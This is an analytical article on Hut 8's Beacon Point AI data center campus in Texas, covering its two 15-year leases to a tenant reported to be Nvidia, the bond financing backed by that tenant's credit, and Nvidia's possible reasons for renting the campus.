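# Why Nvidia became the tenant of Hut 8's Texas AI campus

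## The campus, the two leases and how Nvidia was named

Beacon Point is a data center campus in Nueces County, Texas, near Corpus Christi. Its developer is Hut 8, a Miami company that started out mining bitcoin and now builds data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) and leases them out. In May and July 2026, one company, which Hut 8 did not name, rented the whole campus under two 15-year leases with a combined rent of $19.6 billion. The Financial Times reported on 28 July that the tenant is Nvidia, which sells the chips used in AI data centers.

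AI computing power usually reaches its users through a chain of companies. A developer finds land, secures a grid connection and puts up a building. A cloud company rents the building, fills it with chips and sells computing time. An AI lab buys that time to train its models and serve its users. The cloud company may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta) or a neocloud, such as Lambda or CoreWeave, whose main business is renting out AI chips. Hut 8's first AI campus, River Bend, fits this pattern, with the AI cloud company Fluidstack as its customer, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Surges 30% After Landing Second AI Data Center Lease* (2026).

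Nvidia's usual role in this chain is to sell chips to whoever fills the building, and it has no duty to keep the building full. A tenant, by contrast, owes rent for 15 years whatever happens to the demand for computing. The chain varies: on 1 December 2026, Hut 8 (2026) announced a lease at another site directly with "a developer of frontier AI models", with no cloud company in between. But a lab at least needs the computing power for its own work. If Nvidia is the tenant at Beacon Point, it has taken on a role that its customers usually fill.

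### The site and its power

Hut 8 first planned Beacon Point for bitcoin mining by its affiliate American Bitcoin. Asher Genoot, Hut 8's chief executive, said on the August earnings call that the company had not been sure the location would suit AI work (Hut 8, 2026). With American Bitcoin as a fallback customer, Hut 8 could commit to the power before it had an AI tenant. Nobody ever mined there, and Genoot stressed that the campus is new construction, not a converted bitcoin mine.

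The site covers 525 acres, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8’s $50bn Texas data centre*. It lies near Calallen, on the edge of Corpus Christi, where water is a contentious issue. *Beacon Point AI* (Hofmann, 2026) reported in June, during a Stage 3 drought, that Hut 8 was promising to use no municipal water for cooling. Hut 8 plans to use a closed loop, which recirculates the same coolant.

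Almost everything written about the campus uses two measures of its size. Utility capacity is the power the campus can draw from the grid, which is 1,000 megawatts, or one gigawatt. IT capacity is the part available to the computing equipment, which is 704 megawatts. Cooling and other systems account for the difference. Each of the two buildings has 352 megawatts of IT capacity and needs about 500 megawatts from the grid. The leases are measured in IT capacity, while the phrase "1-gigawatt campus" refers to utility capacity.

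That grid connection is the scarce part. Hut 8 has a signed interconnection agreement for the full 1,000 megawatts with AEP Texas, the local power-delivery company, and the second lease needed no additional capacity. In August, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, delayed a new process for connecting large users in batches, and Hut 8's shares fell after hours. Chris Brendler, an analyst at Rosenblatt Securities, called the risk to the company "relatively small" because Hut 8 had already raised $4.25 billion of debt for the first building, Webull reported. The financing shows what lenders were willing to accept in June, but it is weaker evidence about when the power will arrive.

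### The terms of the leases

Hut 8 (2026) announced the first lease, for 352 megawatts of IT capacity, on 6 May 2026. The tenant must pay rent for a base term of 15 years and may then renew three times, for five years each time. The rent rises by 3% a year and totals $9.8 billion over the base term. On 20 July, Hut 8 (2026) announced the second lease, for another 352 megawatts, with the same tenant, length and price, and on "substantially the same terms".

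The second deal followed from the first, which had given the tenant a right of first offer on the rest of the campus and a short period of exclusivity in which to decide. The second deal took about eleven weeks.

Both leases are triple-net, which means the tenant pays taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. In Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Genoot said the company would pay only for the building's structural frame and the landscaping, so more than 99.9% of the rent would reach the bottom line. Hut 8 therefore gives $9.8 billion as both the value of each contract and its expected net operating income, which is rent less the costs the landlord cannot pass on. The campus will cost its tenant well over the two leases' combined $19.6 billion, because running costs and chips are extra.

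Hut 8's summaries of the leases make it fairly clear that the tenant cannot leave simply because it no longer wants the space. In May, Hut 8 (2026) described its leases, including the first at Beacon Point, as "triple-net, take-or-pay", and it used the same words for the second lease in August. Take-or-pay means that the tenant must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Genoot added on the May call that the contracts allow "no termination for convenience". He said this before the second lease existed, but that lease has "substantially the same terms", so the restriction should apply to it too. The phrase "no termination for convenience" does not establish whether the tenant could leave for cause, for instance if Hut 8 failed to deliver the building.

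### What the rent comes to

The first year's rent follows from the total and the yearly increase. Call it R. If the rent grows by 3% a year, fifteen years of payments add up to:

R × (1.03^15 − 1) / 0.03 = 18.6 × R

Setting this equal to $9.8 billion makes R about $527 million, or $1.5 million for each megawatt of IT capacity. The rent rises to about $797 million by the fifteenth year. It averages $653 million over the term, close to the $655 million a year that Hut 8 expects once the building is fully in service.

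Over thirty years, the same formula gives $25.1 billion, matching the maximum Hut 8 quotes for one lease with every renewal used. So rents seem to keep rising at the same 3% rate through the renewals, with no reset to market prices.

| | One lease | Both leases |
|---|---|---|
| Rent in year 1 | $527 million | $1.05 billion |
| Rent in year 15 | $797 million | $1.59 billion |
| Rent in year 30, if renewed | $1.24 billion | $2.48 billion |
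| Total, years 1 to 15 (owed) | $9.8 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Total, years 16 to 30 (optional) | $15.3 billion | $30.6 billion |
| Total, all 30 years | $25.1 billion | $50.2 billion |

The $50 billion in the headlines therefore assumes that all six renewals on the two leases are exercised, and nobody has yet promised to pay about three fifths of that sum. The renewal pricing seems to benefit the tenant, which holds the options. If rents elsewhere have risen faster than 3% a year by 2042, the tenant can renew at a below-market rent; otherwise it can leave, or threaten to leave and ask for a lower rent. The Next Web's *Hut 8 signs a 15-year, $9.8bn lease for the first phase* pointed out that the renewals are a question for 2042 and beyond, but it seems mistaken in suggesting that what matters now is that Hut 8 has locked in attractive pricing for them.

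The tenant did not pay a premium for Beacon Point, judging by the rent at River Bend, Hut 8's other leased campus. The two leases together were worth $16.8 billion in May. Subtracting Beacon Point's lease leaves about $7 billion for River Bend's 245 megawatts of IT capacity over 15 years. That is roughly $28.6 million per megawatt, compared with $27.8 million at Beacon Point.

In December Hut 8 signed an 18-year, $7.2 billion lease for about 200 megawatts of utility capacity that was already switched on, with the same 3% increases. These figures come from secwatch.observer's *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), an automatic summary of the company's filing. By the same arithmetic, the first year's rent is about $1.5 million per megawatt of grid power, compared with just over $1 million at Beacon Point. A live connection is valuable to a tenant in a hurry, though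 the two leases may also differ in what the landlord has to supply.

In that summary, the base-term value of all Hut 8's AI leases is $35.4 billion. Excluding the new lease, the total is $28.2 billion, up from $26.6 billion in August for the same 1,330 megawatts of utility capacity. Either the terms of an existing lease changed during the autumn, or Hut 8 changed how it calculates the value. It is unclear whether any of the roughly $1.6 billion increase belongs to Beacon Point, so $19.6 billion is best read as its figure at August 2026.

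### When the buildings are due

Hut 8 expects the first power to reach the site in the first quarter of 2027. The first data hall, a large room for computing equipment, should follow in the third quarter of 2027, and the first hall of the second building in the second quarter of 2028. These dates do not cover completion of the whole campus. If each lease starts around when its first hall is delivered, the base terms will end in about 2042 and 2043.

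The schedule for the first building held through the summer. *Power-first execution model compounds* (2026), Hut 8's results of 4 August, repeated both 2027 dates and reported that construction of the first building and the campus substation was underway. On 4 November Hut 8 (2026) described its third quarter as one that "advances contracted projects toward delivery", which is encouraging but gives no dates.

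These dates are worth watching. On the August call, Mark Eidelman, Hut 8's head of investor relations, put it to Genoot that the company had not yet delivered projects of this scale, on this timeline, for customers of this quality. Delay is also a greater financial risk to the tenant than rent. Genoot had earlier recounted a conversation with a veteran data center operator who cared little about the price of the building but worried that a late one would leave tens of billions of dollars of chips idle.

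### How the tenant got a name

Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported that in May Hut 8 called its tenant only a "high-investment-grade company" and declined to say more. Investment grade is a credit rating of BBB- or Baa3 and above, which lets a borrower, or a project that relies on its payments, borrow more cheaply. On the call that morning, Genoot said "high" meant AA- or better, which is at least six steps above the minimum. Few companies are rated that highly.

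On the call, Steve Glagola of the investment bank KBW asked about Nvidia's role at Beacon Point and how it related to the end tenant. Genoot replied that Nvidia was the "technology partner" (the buildings follow DSX, Nvidia's reference design for large AI data centers), then discussed how densely the site could be built. John Todaro of Needham noted that Hut 8 was not calling this a hyperscaler lease and asked whether the tenant was a new kind of customer. "No, you guys know who it is," Genoot said, adding that only so many companies had the balance sheet to sign for 352 megawatts. Taken literally, his "no" suggests the tenant was not Nvidia, which would certainly be a new kind of customer. But it is weak evidence, because he was answering offhand and trying to keep a confidence.

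Nvidia was publicly named as the tenant eight days after the second lease. Rajan and Mukherjee (2026), in *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports*, relayed the Financial Times story for Reuters. Five people familiar with the deal had identified Nvidia, which might sublease the space to neoclouds that buy its chips. A tenant who subleases still owes the landlord the full rent. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Hut 8 did not respond. Nvidia's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the story, saying that the company was working with partners to "accelerate the deployment of efficient AI infrastructure" through DSX. A week later, in its August results, Hut 8 still referred to "the same high-investment-grade tenant".

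The newspaper report has a solid basis in its five sources, and it fits what Hut 8 said in July. The company said it had designed the campus around its tenant's changing requirements, and gave the redesign to Nvidia's DSX as an example. Any large buyer of Nvidia's chips might have asked for the same redesign, though, so this detail supports the report but doesn't prove it, and Nvidia is best described as the reported tenant.

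The secrecy itself is weak evidence either way. The Next Web reasoned that Hut 8 would have strong commercial reasons to publicize such a tenant, so the lease must require its silence. That may be right, but Genoot had given a different reason in May. Many of Hut 8's competitors are private companies that sign leases without announcing them, and he thought that publishing names and terms mostly gave outsiders a chance to talk about his deals. He did want investors to know the tenant's credit rating.

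## How a tenant's credit rating pays for the building

Hut 8 has to spend billions of dollars on each building at Beacon Point before it collects any rent there, and its own business is far too small to support that much debt. Verma and Mohanty (2026), in *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection*, report that analysts' consensus forecast for Hut 8's digital infrastructure revenue is $5 million in 2026 and $1.2 billion in 2028. Its earlier bitcoin-backed credit line from Coinbase was $130 million. Yet in June 2026 a Hut 8 subsidiary borrowed $4.25 billion for the first building, at a fixed rate of 6.129%, from lenders who were relying mainly on the tenant.

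### Borrowing against a lease

Bankers call the method project finance. The developer first signs a tenant, then puts the project into a separate company whose only business is owning the building and the lease. This company borrows the money for construction. Its lenders get first claim on its assets, above all the rent, but they usually have no claim on the developer, which makes the loan "non-recourse". Once the building opens, the rent goes first to interest and repayments, and the developer keeps what is left.

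A lender in this position needs the developer to finish the building and the tenant to pay rent for 15 years afterwards. The developer's experience matters a good deal during construction, but its wealth adds little because the lender has no claim on it. Once the building is finished, repayment depends almost entirely on the tenant. The law firm Clifford Chance wrote in a briefing on these deals that "the rating of the bond is, in substance, a rating of the lease". According to the firm's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026), the tenant's credit and any guarantee of the rent set a ceiling on the bond's rating. A well-drafted lease can bring the rating closer to that ceiling but can't raise the ceiling. The rating agencies also assess whoever will run the data center, and a weak operator can hold the rating down.

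The briefing also explains the terms of the Beacon Point leases. Rating agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant is free to refuse, so lenders size the debt to the base term. The $30.6 billion of optional rent after year 15 is therefore worth almost nothing to a bondholder. A right to terminate for convenience is, in the firm's words, a "non-starter". Agencies also favor triple-net leases and fixed yearly increases, because both make the landlord's income predictable. Hut 8's leases have both features and no such termination right, which suggests that it negotiated them with lenders in mind.

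Developers have more often built with a bank or private loan, then replaced it with a rated bond once the building was finished and earning rent. Hut 8 sold bonds before construction was complete, first in April for River Bend, its Louisiana campus. Milbank (2026), Hut 8's law firm, called River Bend the first data center project with a single sponsor (the company behind a project) to sell investment-grade construction bonds. That claim excludes a Michigan campus with two sponsors, which sold a much larger issue at about the same time.

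### The bonds for the first building

Press accounts round the Beacon Point bond issue up to $4.3 billion. Hut 8 (2026) gave the exact terms on 4 June. The borrower is Beacon Point DC LLC, a wholly owned subsidiary of Hut 8. It pays interest every May and November, starts repaying the principal on 30 May 2030 and makes its last payment on 30 November 2042. The repayments clear the whole debt, so the borrower won't need a new loan at the end. Bondholders have first claim on nearly all of the borrower's assets and on the shares in the borrower, which its direct parent has pledged, but they have no claim on Hut 8 itself.

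The bond money pays for a building of six data halls and for the campus substation. It also funds reserves for payments on the bonds, which the project needs because about $250 million of interest falls due by the end of May 2027, before Hut 8 expects to deliver the first data hall. The borrower is in effect using part of the loan to pay its interest, which is normal for a building that earns nothing yet.

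Hut 8 (2026) closed the bond sale on 9 June and reported that investors had asked for substantially more bonds than were available. Moody's rated the bonds Baa2, one step above the lowest investment-grade rating. The tenant's own rating of AA- or better is still only Hut 8's description, given as of the day of the announcement, and the rating could change by 2035.

The Beacon Point bonds' Baa2 rating is equivalent to BBB on the scale Hut 8 used for the tenant, so the bonds are rated at least five steps below the company whose rent will repay them. Clifford Chance attributes gaps like this to the structure of the deal, for instance the risk that the building is finished late or the need to refinance a large final payment. These bonds have no large final payment, so construction risk probably explains most of the gap.

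Debt on finished buildings can get much higher ratings. Another rating agency, KBRA (2026), gave an A+ to $3.25 billion of loans to QTS, a data center company, backed by twelve completed centers with investment-grade tenants. Having no construction risk surely helps, though some of the difference must come from having twelve sites, and KBRA's methods differ from Moody's.

Hut 8 has passed some of that risk to its builder. King & Spalding (2026), the law firm that negotiated the construction contract, described it as a multi-billion-dollar agreement with the engineering company Jacobs. Clifford Chance adds that the financing relies on a guaranteed maximum price, under which the contractor normally absorbs overruns above an agreed figure. Beacon Point's borrower also has almost four years from the issue of its bonds before it must begin repaying principal, compared with about two years for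 River Bend's. A delay of some months would cost interest and rent, but the first repayment of principal would not yet be due.

To protect the lease, the contract for the River Bend bonds limits the borrower's freedom to change the lease or the guarantee, take on more debt, pay dividends or go into any other business, according to Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). If the lease ends in a default, the borrower must offer to buy the bonds back at face value. This may not protect bondholders much, because a company whose only asset is an empty data center would struggle to find the money. The Beacon Point contract probably has similar terms, since BamSEC's *Hut 8 Corp*, a list of the company's contracts with bondholders, shows the same trustee and almost the same number of pages.

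Milbank, which also worked on the Beacon Point bonds, described the building as fully leased to "a hyperscale tenant" (Milbank, 2026), which is an odd phrase for Nvidia. Clifford Chance likewise wrote of a hyperscaler taking the space directly. Both firms published in July, before the Financial Times named Nvidia. Milbank presumably knew who the tenant was, so its wording counts a little against the newspaper's report. But Milbank's announcement also calls the bonds both "investment-grade" and "high yield", which are opposites, so its labels are not very reliable.

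The funding of the second building is less clear. Hut 8 said in July, when it announced the second lease, that it had financed the first phase with investment-grade debt, had bought the equipment with long delivery times for the second and was preparing the site. It did not say where the rest of the money would come from. BamSEC's list showed no newer bond contract at the end of August. In November Hut 8 reported an increase in "committed, non-dilutive funding capacity", meaning money it can raise without issuing shares. Some of this may be for Beacon Point. The most likely source seems to be a second bond like the first, though it might be somewhat smaller because the first already pays for the substation.

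### What the rent is worth to a lender

A dollar of rent in 2042 is worth much less than a dollar today. To compare the lease with the debt, a lender discounts each year's rent at an interest rate, and the bonds' own rate of 6.129% is a natural choice. The rent starts at $527 million and grows by 3% a year for 15 years. If the tenant pays once a year, at the end of the year, the present value is:

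$527 million × [1 − (1.03 / 1.06129)^15] / (0.06129 − 0.03) = about $6.1 billion

This is the value on the day the lease starts, assuming rent on the whole building starts at once. In June 2026, when investors bought the bonds, that day was more than a year away, and the same rent was worth about $5.7 billion. Hall-by-hall delivery would lower the figure a little, and monthly rent payments would raise it. Under any of these assumptions, the base rent is worth well over the $4.25 billion of debt. Lenders would have to discount the rent at almost 12% for its value at the start of the lease to fall to the size of the loan.

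Interest on the full debt is about $260 million a year, so the first year's rent covers it twice. That ratio overstates how well the rent covers the debt, because it leaves out the principal. Hut 8 announced the dates of the repayments but not their amounts. There are 26 half-yearly payments from May 2030. As a rough estimate, if the combined payments of interest and principal are all the same size, they come to about $479 million a year.

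| | Annual rent | Annual payment on the bonds | Rent divided by payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lease year, interest only | $527 million | $260 million | 2.0 |
| 2030, first year of repayments | about $560 million | $479 million | 1.2 |
| Last lease year | $797 million | $479 million | 1.7 |

The actual schedule may follow the rent more closely, with smaller repayments at first and larger ones later. Either way, the cushion in 2030 is thin for a building with one tenant. Lenders appear to accept this. The River Bend bond contract lets the borrower pay off some of the debt at face value if its income falls below 1.1 times what it owes for the year, to bring the ratio back to about 1.1. Such a small margin makes sense only if missed rent is very unlikely.

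This financing also requires very little of the developer's own money. The River Bend bonds covered 95% of the project's cost, according to Milbank, and Chowdhry (2026), in *Hut 8*, reported that they returned about $184 million that Hut 8 had already put in. At the same ratio, the first building at Beacon Point would cost about $4.5 billion, and Hut 8 would have to supply a little over $200 million. Assuming level payments, as above, interest and principal on the Beacon Point bonds would total about $7.1 billion over their life, including the early interest paid from the reserves. That would leave Hut 8 with roughly $2.9 billion of the base rent, before tax and overheads, and a debt-free building.

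If the 15-year lease term began when the first hall is ready, in the third quarter of 2027, it would end in the third quarter of 2042, before the last bond payment on 30 November of that year. Clifford Chance advises that debt should be repaid within the base term. If Hut 8's lenders insisted on this, the full 15 years probably start a few months after the first hall is ready, perhaps once the tenant has more of the building.

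### Three ways to supply the credit

Hut 8 has now signed AI leases backed by three kinds of credit. At Beacon Point, the tenant itself has the strong rating and owes the rent directly once Hut 8 hands over the space. Because of that rating, the lease doesn't require anyone else to back the rent.

River Bend's tenant, Fluidstack, has no credit rating, so Google provides a backstop, which is a promise to pay if the tenant does not. When Hut 8 announced the lease in December 2025, it said that the backstop would cover the rent and related costs for the 15-year base term, and that the computing power was for Anthropic, the AI lab. Anthropic's payments as a customer help Fluidstack pay the rent, but the bondholders rely on Google's guarantee for protection.

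When a guarantee takes effect matters as much as its size. Clifford Chance recommends that the guarantor sign it at the same time as the lease. If the guarantee starts only when rent does, bondholders have no strong company backing the lease during construction, and Clifford Chance classes such deals as high-yield, or below investment grade. It classes River Bend as investment grade, which suggests that the guarantee took effect early enough to satisfy the rating agencies.

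The third kind is the lease of 1 December 2026 with an unnamed developer of frontier AI models. The automatic summary on secwatch.observer lists an average income of $400 million a year over 18 years, two optional ten-year renewals, and project-level funding with no new Hut 8 shares. It mentions neither a credit rating nor a backstop, although Hut 8 had advertised in July that investment-grade companies either rented or backstopped all of its AI capacity. The omission is only a hint that the new lease is different, because an automatic summary could easily miss a guarantee. If there is no guarantor, the AI developer alone owes the rent, and lenders have to judge whether it will still be paying in 2045.

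| | Beacon Point, first building | River Bend | December 2026 lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Unnamed, AA- or better; reportedly Nvidia | Fluidstack, unrated | Unnamed AI developer |
| Who pays if the tenant does not | Nobody | Google | No supporter known |
| Base rent | $9.8 billion over 15 years | About $7 billion over 15 years | $7.2 billion over 18 years |
| Project funding | $4.25 billion of bonds at 6.129% | $3.25 billion of bonds at 6.192% | Project-level, no new shares |
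| Bond rating | Baa2 (Moody's) | BBB- (S&P and Fitch) | None known |

The December project may still reassure lenders somewhat. The power is already connected, and EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) gave a completion target of the second quarter of 2027, which leaves less time for problems. But a Hut 8 affiliate will do the building work itself for the first time, so lenders may not have an outside contractor's price guarantee.

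### How much the better tenant saves

Bond investors charge for risk through the extra interest they get above US government bonds. For Beacon Point, the extra was 1.65 percentage points, 0.20 less than for River Bend six weeks earlier. The two projects' interest rates differ by only 0.06 points because government bond yields rose in between. On $4.25 billion, 0.20 points is initially worth about $8.5 million a year, compared with total annual interest of $260 million.

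Hut 8 presented the price and the higher rating as improvements on River Bend. Clifford Chance is more cautious, which seems right. Different agencies rated the two issues, so the one-step gap in ratings may reflect differences in the agencies' methods. Clifford Chance considers the price a better signal than the rating. It finds the price consistent with investors giving better terms for a direct tenant than for a guaranteed one, but the two issues also differed in timing and in their protections against construction risk.

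Even if the tenant explains the whole 0.20 points, the saving is small. Hut 8 also borrowed slightly more per dollar of base rent at River Bend (46 cents) than at Beacon Point (43 cents), so the guarantee at River Bend did not obviously limit the size of the loan. A strong company's backstop seems to help finance a building almost as well as its own lease does. So if Nvidia is the tenant, cheaper debt for Hut 8 is a poor explanation for why Nvidia signed the lease itself instead of guaranteeing someone else's.

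A tenant with a lower credit rating than Nvidia's can also support investment-grade bonds. KBRA (2026) rated $14 billion of construction bonds for the Michigan campus, where Oracle guarantees the leases, at BBB, the equivalent of Baa2. Clifford Chance says that rating follows Oracle's own. Beacon Point's bonds received an equivalent rating from a different agency, even though Nvidia is rated several steps higher than Oracle. Above a certain point, a stronger tenant may do little to raise the rating of bonds for a building that is not yet built.

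Borrowing would cost much more than in these deals if no strong company stood behind the rent. Clifford Chance classes a bond as high-yield if the tenant is unrated and the support is late, capped or missing. Suppose, for illustration, that investors asked 9% for such a bond. With the same $4.25 billion loan and repayment dates, yearly interest would rise from $260 million to about $383 million. From 2030 the level payments would be about $561 million a year, nearly the entire rent, and lenders would not accept a project with so little cushion.

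To restore the original cushion, Hut 8 would have to cut the loan to about $3.6 billion and find more than $600 million elsewhere. That is about three times what it would need to contribute to the first building at River Bend's 95% ratio. The December lease would lose value to lenders in the same way. Discounted to the start of the lease, its base rent is worth about $4.1 billion at Beacon Point's 6.129% and about $3.3 billion at 9%.

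## What Nvidia gains by signing the lease itself

A guarantee like Google's at River Bend would have helped Hut 8 finance the Texas campus almost as well as a lease. So if Nvidia is the tenant, it presumably wanted more than to help Hut 8 borrow.

Nvidia has not discussed Beacon Point, but it has explained why it rents data centers for other companies. In its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, Nvidia (2026) listed $20 billion of data center leases "for third party", which it expects to "reassign" to other companies. The leases last about fifteen years and start in its fiscal years 2028 and 2029 (February 2027 to January 2029). The amount, length and dates match Beacon Point. Nvidia does not name a landlord in the note on these leases, so the note does not confirm the Financial Times report, but it makes the report considerably more likely to be right.

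### Power and credit, the reasons Nvidia gives

Nvidia warns in its filing that customers may run short of "land, power, and shell" (the shell is the building without its computing equipment) and may put off buying new chips if they have nowhere to install them. Nvidia would then be left with a great deal of stock, because it had committed to $279 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. About $88 billion of that falls in fiscal 2029, when Beacon Point's second building should open.

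Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in August that land, power and building shells are "often two to three years out", according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026). Hut 8 expects to deliver the first halls at Beacon Point sooner, about fifteen months after signing the lease for the first building and less than two years after signing the lease for the second. *500亿美元得州数据中心神秘租户身份揭晓* (钟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, quoted an unnamed executive familiar with the deal who said that Nvidia had used its money to force open the door to power.

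Scarce power explains why someone would rent the campus better than it explains why Nvidia would, because another tenant would probably have taken the grid connection and bought at least some Nvidia chips. Chip supply is also a tighter constraint than buildings at the moment. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, said customers' forecasts pointed to growth of 100% in the next fiscal year, while supply would allow about 70%. She expected the shortage to last at least until the end of fiscal 2028, in January 2028. The lease therefore makes most sense as preparation for 2028 and later, when Nvidia may have more chips than its customers can plug in.

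Nvidia's credit better explains why it would sign the lease itself. Nvidia says in the filing that it believes AI clouds and AI labs have plenty of demand but "currently lack" the long-term contracts and investment-grade financing they need. It expects large cloud companies and other investment-grade customers to keep finding their own sites, so its leases are meant to benefit AI clouds and labs. *칩 팔기 위해 데이터센터 빌리는 엔비디아…고개드는 '순환금융' 우려* (박, 2026), a Korean news article, cites a similar reading from the Wall Street Journal, that Nvidia's high credit standing helps data center developers raise money.

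Nvidia has a commercial reason to want these customers to grow. Its sales to hyperscalers rose 13% in the quarter to July, while sales to its other data center customers, including neoclouds, rose 25%. Kress said the second group would make up roughly half of the data center business. Tunguz (2026), an investor, infers that Nvidia uses leases, guarantees and share purchases to fund the buyers who are making up for slower growth at the hyperscalers. His inference agrees with Nvidia's account of which customers need help.

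### Choosing the cloud company and the chips

As the tenant, Nvidia can decide who uses the campus. 钟 argues that subleasing to neoclouds would give it control over the companies between itself and the end users. Nvidia has never given this as a motive, but when powered buildings are scarce, whoever allocates them has a large say in which cloud companies grow.

Nvidia reportedly chose Lambda to use Beacon Point. 赵, in *Anthropic 350亿美元云大单背后，真正的房东是英伟达*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Lambda will use the campus to serve a $35 billion contract with Anthropic. Nvidia would then be Lambda's chip supplier, one of its investors and its landlord. But Nvidia may have picked Lambda simply because Lambda had found a customer, so this doesn't show that Nvidia took the lease to favor Lambda.

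Keeping rival chips out is a more valuable kind of control. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, AMD sells a competing line, and OpenAI is reportedly developing one. Google also uses its credit to help developers borrow, as it did at River Bend. 钟 reports that bankers estimate a guarantee from a large technology company roughly halves a project's financing cost. If Google backs enough data centers, its chips may fill some of the space that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia's.

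In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's payments at another campus, which SB Energy owns in Pike County, Ohio. Nvidia's filing says that "in exchange for the guarantees", the site will host only Nvidia equipment, subject to limited exceptions. Nobody has published a similar clause for Beacon Point. As the tenant, Nvidia may not need one from Hut 8, because it could write the condition into its agreement with whichever company takes the space.

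Anthropic shows why exclusivity could be valuable to Nvidia. It buys chips and cloud services from Google and is working on chips of its own, according to 赵, so Nvidia can't count on its business. The choice of chips will also come up again when the first equipment wears out or becomes outdated, and a hyperscaler with its own lease could then switch to its own chips. Nvidia could prevent that at Beacon Point as long as it kept some control, but if it reassigned the leases outright, it would need a contract term to keep its rivals out.

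### What DSX changed at Beacon Point

Nvidia's DSX reference design is a set of plans that developers can adapt for a building, its power and cooling, and the computing equipment inside. It combines Nvidia's technology with equipment from other manufacturers. Nvidia stands to gain because a building laid out for its systems from the start should be quicker to fill with them.

Hut 8 originally planned 224 megawatts of IT capacity for the first building and raised this to 352 after adopting DSX. It described this as 57% more capacity "within the same land and utility footprint". (Its announcement refers to the first "data hall", but the figures fit the whole building.) BingX's *Hut 8 Inks $9.8B 15-Year Lease for Texas AI Data Center* reported that Hut 8 attributed the increase to the greater power density of the racks, the cabinets that hold the chips. If each rack uses more power, the same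 floor can hold more computing.

Denser racks let the extra capacity fit on the same land, but the power for it must already have been available. If the same 500 megawatts of utility capacity served both versions, the first plan had 2.2 megawatts of grid capacity for every megawatt of computing, and the new one has 1.4. Cooling could hardly account for so much in the first plan. More likely, the building would have run out of floor space with much of its grid connection unused, and the denser racks use that spare power.

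River Bend has 245 megawatts of IT capacity on 330 megawatts of utility capacity, or 1.35 megawatts from the grid for each megawatt of computing. Beacon Point's ratio after the redesign is ordinary by comparison, so the 57% gain reflects the first plan's low IT capacity as much as it reflects DSX. The extra 128 megawatts is still worth about $3.6 billion in base rent to Hut 8, and more than that to Nvidia in equipment sales.

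Proving that DSX works looks more like a side benefit of the lease than a reason to sign for 15 years. Nvidia's spokesperson did answer the Financial Times story by talking about DSX, which is the closest the company has come to stating a motive for this particular site, and a working gigawatt campus would help persuade other developers. But Kress said in August that neoclouds were already using DSX designs to open data centers faster, and Nvidia had announced another DSX project in Japan. Nvidia could also have supplied the design without paying rent, as it appeared to be doing when Hut 8 called it the "technology partner" in May.

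### The sales at stake

Kress gave figures on the August call that allow a rough estimate of what Nvidia could sell into the campus. A gigawatt of data center capacity brought Nvidia about $18 billion of revenue with its Hopper generation of chips, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin, which began shipping that month. The figure has risen partly because Nvidia now sells more of what goes into the building, including processors and networking. For Beacon Point's 704 megawatts of IT capacity, the newest figure gives:

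0.704 × $40 billion = about $28 billion

| Generation | Nvidia revenue per gigawatt | Revenue from filling 704 megawatts once |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | $18 billion | $12.7 billion |
| Blackwell | $25 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Vera Rubin | $40 billion | $28.2 billion |

Kress did not specify whether she meant IT capacity or utility capacity, but the $28 billion estimate can be checked against her figures for the Ohio campus. Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2'26–FY'27*, quotes her estimate that each generation of equipment there could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion. The site has about 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity, so that is $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, or $25 billion to $33 billion at Beacon Point's size. The $28 billion estimate falls within that range. It could be too low for the second building, since Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and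 a new generation, Feynman, in 2028, and Huang said revenue per gigawatt was heading "higher".

Paying for data center capacity makes more sense for Nvidia as the amount of equipment it can sell per megawatt rises. Filling the buildings once with Hopper systems would have brought in less than the $19.6 billion base rent, while filling them once with Vera Rubin systems brings in over 40% more than the rent. Huang put the equivalent figure for non-AI computing at $3 billion to $5 billion per gigawatt, and at that level no chip company would have considered renting a campus to sell its products.

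Comparing revenue with rent overstates Nvidia's gain because it ignores the cost of the goods sold. At the gross margin of 72% to 73% that Nvidia expected for fiscal 2028, $28 billion of sales would leave about $20 billion after that cost. The comparison also overstates what the rent would cost Nvidia. Because the rent is paid over 15 years, it would be worth about $12 billion when the leases start, using the same discount rate as Hut 8's bonds, and a subtenant may repay most or all of it.

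The bigger difficulty is that Nvidia might have made many of these sales without the leases. In the worst case, where no subtenant ever paid and Nvidia lost the full $12 billion, the leases would still pay for themselves if about 60% of the sales depended on them. If subtenants repaid half the rent, that share would fall to 30%, and if they repaid all of it, any extra sale would be a gain. These figures exclude the buildings' running costs.

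While Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the share of sales that are truly extra is probably small. That share should be larger if supply catches up with demand, or if another tenant would have installed a different company's chips. Replacing the equipment during the lease would also add sales without requiring a new site. Kress made this argument about the Ohio commitment, saying it secures a long-lived site whose equipment "can be upgraded repeatedly".

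Nvidia can easily afford the rent for now. The rent averages $1.31 billion a year for the two buildings, and Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October, so a year's rent is about one day's sales.

### Who else could have signed

A hyperscaler could have afforded the campus, but no public evidence shows that one wanted it or turned it down, and Nvidia may simply have got there first. Once Nvidia had the first lease, its right of first offer on the rest of the site put it ahead of everyone else for the second. A hyperscaler would have been a safe tenant, but Nvidia would have been less sure that its chips would fill the site. These companies still buy huge numbers of Nvidia chips, and Amazon's cloud business agreed in August to install another 2 million. But those that have their own chips can choose for each building whether to use Nvidia's.

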